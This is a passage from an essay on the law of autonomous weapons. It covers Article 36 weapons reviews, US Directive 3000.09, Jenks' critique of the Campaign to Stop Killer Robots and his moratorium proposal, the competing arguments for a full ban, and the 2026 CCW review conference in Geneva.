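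Buchan's test works for updates that engineers install, because somebody knows what has changed. It is much harder to apply to a weapon that learns in the field, because nobody can tell whether a change is material without measuring how the weapon now behaves. An army could avoid this problem by freezing the software before each mission and testing it again after any further training.

Even frozen software can be hard to review. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so good test results may be partly due to luck. The training data may not resemble the battlefield, and an enemy might alter a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport. Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewers. If the experts cannot, the reviewers may have to restrict the weapon to defence, predictable surroundings or direct human control,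 and may reject it if those limits are not enough.

### The American rules

The US government has adopted an official procedure based on the view that existing law is adequate. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". He considered human control useful for complying with the law of war, but not an end in itself.

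The United States denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, and its own reviews cover only weapons and weapon systems. A program like Lavender might therefore go unreviewed unless lawyers treated it as part of a weapon system.

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon updated in January 2023, adds requirements for autonomy. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise what the Department of Defense calls "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not cover cyber tools, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

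Some weapons need approval from senior officials in addition to the ordinary weapons review. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve such a weapon before formal development. The vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment must then approve it before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

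Outsiders cannot tell how much difference the senior review makes. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to undergo it. The outlet inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or officials had granted waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not discuss the process for any particular weapon. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. These reports allow Congress to detect overuse of waivers but do not make the legal reviews public.

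On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the new version should cover software that selects targets and commands drones, as well as the drones themselves. This would bring more of the decision to attack under the directive, but would still leave out a system like Lavender as long as a person approves each target.

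### States as judges of their own weapons

The campaign group Article 36 argued in 2016 that national reviews could not settle the problem of autonomous weapons, and said that fewer than thirty states were known to have a review process. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than twenty were known to conduct reviews, although more than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. Both figures are old and exclude any secret reviews. But Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, also describes implementation of Article 36 of the Protocol as poor.

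The group also objected that each state judges its own weapons, usually in secret, and that no international body checks the result. This problem would remain even if every state conducted reviews. The group found no evidence that reviews had ever kept a problematic weapon out of service. It argued that reviewers lack a common standard for human control, and that a weapon one state approves may change warfare for all the others. Official policies still differ on the standard. The Cove, an Australian Army website, contrasts American "human judgment" with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

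Supporters of reviews mostly reply that states should conduct them better and share what they learn. SIPRI argues that testing autonomous features is so technical and expensive that states have a strong incentive to cooperate. France has proposed exchanging information on procedures, and in 2022 six states, including the United States and Britain, put forward a joint list of good practices. Sharing of this kind would help a state that wants to comply but lacks the means, but it would do less to restrain a state that approves whatever its army asks for, because governments can publish their procedures without revealing any of their decisions.

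The group suggested stronger remedies, drawing on research with Harvard Law School into how regulators handle medicines, pesticides and nuclear power. Independent bodies would enforce the rules, and a review would reopen automatically when new evidence of harm appeared. States could adopt automatic reopening without giving up much secrecy, but an independent inspector would need access to classified test results, which few armed forces are likely to grant.

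## Whether existing law is enough or a ban is needed

In weapons reviews, each state judges its own weapons. A treaty could settle some of those judgements in advance by forbidding certain weapons or uses. Jenks' main contribution to the debate over such a treaty is *False Rubicons* (2016), which criticises the proposed ban and offers a narrower measure instead.

### The argument against the Campaign

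Jenks begins with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which warns about future weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. Phalanx and other existing weapons can already do this, so a ban based on that ability would cover some of them too. The Campaign cannot say which existing weapons it would ban, and Jenks thinks this is why the talks have stalled.

Mary Wareham, the Campaign's coordinator, rejected this reasoning, telling Inverse that Patriot was "absolutely not" within the scope of the ban and that governments would decide how to define the weapons. But if governments write the definition, the Campaign cannot promise that Patriot will fall outside it.

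But Wareham was probably right about what most participants had in mind. Frank Sauer, who supports a ban, wrote for the Arms Control Association that experts and diplomats tacitly understood the debate to be mainly about future mobile weapons that would seek out and attack targets using their own sensors and software. He acknowledged a grey area, including border guns that target people, as well as systems that automatically fire back at the source of incoming shells.

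Jenks is right that someone has to define which weapons a ban covers, but a campaign can start before that and still succeed. In 2007 a group of states pledged in Oslo to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm" to civilians, and they did not settle which weapons this meant until they completed the treaty in 2008. They exempted munitions that meet a list of technical conditions, including that each submunition can detect and engage a single target. Governments could exempt missile defences from a treaty on autonomous weapons in a similar way.

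Jenks makes a better point about how governments use vagueness. He told Inverse that some states benefit from "willful confusion" because they care more about appearing to work towards an agreement than about reaching one. A narrower definition might make a ban more attractive to these states, or at least make it harder for them to refuse one without revealing their intentions.

### Did "killer robots" cause a moral panic?

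Jenks accuses the Campaign of inciting "moral panic", a term sociologists use for public alarm out of proportion to the threat. He concedes in the abstract for his University of Oxford talk that this has been "effective marketing".

A survey experiment tested whether the Campaign's language affects public opinion. According to the politics blog Duck of Minerva, 500 Americans answered a question about "autonomous weapons" and another 500 answered the same question about "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference. Most Americans opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly, and a majority supported a campaign to ban them, whatever its name. With groups of this size, the survey could have missed a difference of about six percentage points, but probably not a much larger one.

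The result counts against the idea that the phrase itself turned the public against these weapons. It doesn't show whether science fiction had already frightened both groups, or whether the name helped the Campaign get attention from journalists and diplomats. The second possibility is closer to what Jenks means by marketing. Widespread opposition also doesn't prove that people are panicking, because someone can calmly object to letting a machine decide whom to kill.

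### From objection to moratorium

In 2013 Jenks responded to Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who had called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots. The SMU interview uses both "ban" and "moratorium" for Heyns' proposal. Jenks called a ban "unrealistic, belated and short-sighted". Three years later, Jenks himself proposed a moratorium, limited to autonomous weapons designed primarily to kill people.

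The narrower scope deals with two of his earlier complaints about a general ban. A moratorium on these weapons is more realistic because it would let navies keep their missile defences. It also comes less late, because most of the autonomous weapons then in service were built to hit objects rather than people.

But the moratorium is hard to reconcile with another argument he made in 2013, that machines might one day distinguish combatants from civilians better than people do. That ability matters most in weapons that target people, which are the ones the moratorium would cover. A moratorium could avoid this conflict by ending once tests showed that machines could make the distinction reliably enough. However, someone would have to decide what error rate was acceptable, and armies would have to keep developing the weapons to test them.

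Jenks presents the moratorium as an alternative to the Campaign's ban. He does not describe it as a remedy for a gap in the law, so what it implies about existing law is open to interpretation. It may simply be a prudent policy choice that leaves the legal argument intact. A government can believe that existing law is enough and still want to delay the riskiest kind of weapon until engineers understand it better.

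The moratorium can also be read as a concession that some commanders and weapons reviewers are likely to misjudge a weapon or a mission, or to approve weapons they should not. If they could be relied on to judge each case correctly, they would reject the dangerous anti-personnel weapons one by one, and nobody would need to suspend the whole category.

The prudential reading fits a temporary measure better. But the abstract for the Oxford talk goes further and suggests narrowing "the proposed ban" to weapons whose primary use is to target personnel. A permanent ban would forbid these weapons even where a commander could use them lawfully, such as on a trench line far from any civilians. This departs from the view that a weapon's legality depends on where and how an army uses it. Either way, the proposal implies that existing law, as states apply it, may not protect people well enough from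 one kind of weapon.

Jenks may also have doubted partial measures. Wareham told Inverse that partial bans "can end up being rabbit holes", and the magazine reported that Jenks agreed, though it did not quote him. That view is in some tension with his own proposal, which is also partial.

The proposal would also be difficult to apply. A small drone that targets trucks also kills their drivers, and an army might be able to make it target soldiers by changing its software. Its makers could still truthfully say they had designed it to destroy vehicles. The Oxford wording, which refers to a weapon's primary use, would cover a drone repurposed this way, but only after the army had used it against people often enough to show a pattern.

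### Proposals for new rules

In *Targeting people* (2019), the campaign group Article 36 also singles out weapons that target people. It argues for prohibiting them, partly because of "algorithmic bias", the tendency of recognition software to make more mistakes about some groups of people than others. But it does not think this prohibition would be enough. The ICRC has taken a similar position since 2021, with more detailed rules for the weapons it would not prohibit.

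| Position | Autonomous weapons that target people | Other autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jenks (2016) | Moratorium | Existing law |
| Article 36 (2019) | Ban | Further rules |
| ICRC (since 2021) | Ban | Ban on unpredictable weapons; limits on the targets, area, duration and scale of use for the rest, with human supervision |
| O'Connell | Ban | Ban |
| United States (2026) | Existing law and non-binding guidelines | Existing law and non-binding guidelines |

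The Campaign also no longer asks only for a blanket ban. It now wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons, including those that target people, and regulates others. This change addresses much of Jenks' complaint that the Campaign could not separate the weapons it wanted to ban from the rest.

The weakness of Jenks' proposal is that weapons aimed at objects can also kill many civilians, as the ship-hunting weapon could in a busy area. Jenks relies on the commander to see that such an area is unsuitable. The ICRC instead recommends a treaty that would, among other limits, confine these weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as Jenks' submarine, and to situations where civilians are not present.

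The ICRC's rules follow much of Jenks' reasoning about place and target but leave the commander less discretion. They would sometimes forbid an attack that a careful commander could have justified. But they would be easier to enforce, because outsiders can often find out where an army used a weapon, but rarely what the commander knew about the traffic there or how they weighed it.

Many governments want any treaty on autonomous weapons to require "meaningful human control". *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) shows how differently states could interpret this phrase. One might require a person to approve every action, another might accept an operator who can veto the weapon's choices, and a third might consider the original programming sufficient. Crootof thinks the vagueness has some value, since states often agree on a principle first and work out its content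 later. The existing ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature is also imprecise.

But Crootof would not let the new principle override distinction, proportionality or precautions. Her example of a difficult case is cyber defence, where attacks move too fast for a person to approve each response and requiring approval would be dangerous. Approval is also no real check when an untrained operator presses a button whenever a red light comes on. That operator is a "human rubber stamp" and likely to become the scapegoat when something goes wrong. A treaty that only required a person to press the button would allow this arrangement but ban a better-tested weapon that needed no button. Jenks' emphasis on what a weapon does and where it operates is a useful corrective.

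### The case for a full ban

O'Connell, the international lawyer who doubts that anyone can predict what learning weapons will do, defends a complete ban. She says supporters of a ban believe that autonomous weapons are already unlawful and want a treaty to make that explicit. She and Jenks therefore both appeal to existing law but reach opposite conclusions. Their disagreement is a reason to adopt a written rule, because armies need to know whether they may use a weapon and cannot learn this from law that experts read in contradictory ways.

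O'Connell attributes resistance to a ban to political realism, a theory that emphasises military superiority. She thinks realism explains why China, Russia and the United States have all worked to prevent a ban. She contrasts it with a belief in the rule of law that draws on natural law, a tradition that combines legal and moral teaching. She may be right about the governments, but her explanation doesn't address Jenks's objections, which concern civilian casualties and workable definitions more than military advantage.

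She argues that mechanised killing offends human dignity even if the weapon could be trusted to obey the law. A soldier can recognise the target as a person and may decide not to fire. However good its software, a machine matches sensor data to a pattern, and nobody has considered the particular person who dies.

The usual reply is that war has long involved impersonal killing. An artillery crew may never see the people its shells hit, and a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. But mines also lend some support to a ban, since most states have banned anti-personnel mines, though mainly because they harm civilians. Artillery is the stronger comparison, but an artillery crew or its commander chooses a particular place to hit at a particular time, and nobody makes that choice when a weapon searches for hours.

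Even if the dignity argument succeeds, it applies most clearly to weapons that target people, since shooting down an uncrewed missile violates no one's dignity. The argument therefore supports making something like Jenks' moratorium permanent much more than it supports banning naval defences.

The argument from accountability also applies to accurate weapons. Human Rights Watch warned that a weapon's ability to act autonomously would interfere with legal accountability. If a soldier deliberately shoots a prisoner, a court can convict the soldier, as well as a commander who knew or should have known of the crime and did nothing. But if an autonomous weapon shoots a prisoner because of an unforeseen error, there may be no one who had the knowledge or intent that a criminal conviction requires.

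This gap is real but narrower than it may seem. A commander who sends a weapon into a town despite poor test results can still be guilty of a crime, and the state remains responsible for what its armed forces do. Human soldiers who make honest mistakes often aren't convicted either. But with autonomous weapons, more wrongful deaths could count as honest mistakes, because engineers, reviewers and commanders each know only part of what went wrong. Governments have been slow to deal with this. Ford and Jenks reported in Just Security that most states at the 2016 meeting referred to an "accountability chain", usually without explaining what it was.

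A treaty could address accountability without banning anything, for example by requiring armies to name a responsible commander for each mission and keep records of what the weapon detected. O'Connell's case for a complete ban therefore depends mainly on the arguments about unpredictability and dignity. Engineers may be able to reduce unpredictability, and the dignity argument does not apply equally to every target.

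### Jenks' forecast and the war in Ukraine

In *The Gathering Swarm*, Jenks predicted in 2017 that an outright ban was unlikely and that offensive autonomous weapons would follow the defensive ones. He expected states to build weapons to defeat improved defences, such as swarms of drones that act together.

The prediction about offensive weapons now looks largely right, although the evidence for full autonomy is thin. Combatants in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East have used semi-autonomous weapons with AI assistance, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risks, pointed to media reports of early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Heller wrote in 2023 that Ukraine's Punisher drone could attack without human intervention when it worked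 with a smaller reconnaissance drone. But a person may have chosen the target beforehand, in which case the Punisher would not be an autonomous weapon by Jenks' definition.

The motive for autonomy seems to have differed from the one Jenks emphasised. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links that pilots use to control drones, so a drone that can finish an attack alone is useful even if the enemy has no swarms.

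Jenks also expected driverless cars and robotic surgery to change how the public views autonomous machines, though he left open whether people would come to accept autonomous weapons. Far more governments now want new law of some kind. Inverse reported that 19 countries supported the Campaign's blanket ban in early 2017. In November 2026 the Campaign counted 98 in favour of a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a binding agreement need not be a ban.

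### The 2026 review conference

The CCW's expert group adopted a report in September 2026. According to Løvold, the United States and Russia had heavily weakened it before it was adopted. The review conference then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty.

The conference chair proposed two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol. Most of the CCW's 128 parties supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing law was enough, while the ICRC said the law did not adequately address the specific risks of autonomous weapons. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, The Straits Times reported. Britain, France and Germany wanted negotiations that left the legal status open.

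Løvold describes how the text shrank over the week. By Thursday evening, it included a heavily qualified sentence saying that the agreement would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". This wording came close to the American view of the law. At about two on Saturday morning, a further draft contained a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

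Countries now have two years to suggest rules, which may be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Negotiators told NPR that this was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still work. Because the CCW decides by consensus, Russia or the United States can block a binding text again.

The outcome supports Jenks' forecast that an outright ban was unlikely, but not his explanation for the stalemate. Russia objected to negotiation itself, and a better definition would not have changed that. Ford and Jenks had recorded an early sign of this in 2016, when a Russian representative said Russia might withdraw from the consensus if the planned expert group became more than a place for discussion. The outcome also does not show that existing law is adequate, since a state can veto a treaty for reasons unrelated to the quality of the law.

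Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of the cluster munitions ban did this in 2007 and had a treaty the following year. The United States and Russia never joined it, and they would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too. Their armed forces would then be bound only by the existing rules, while states that joined would accept stricter ones.
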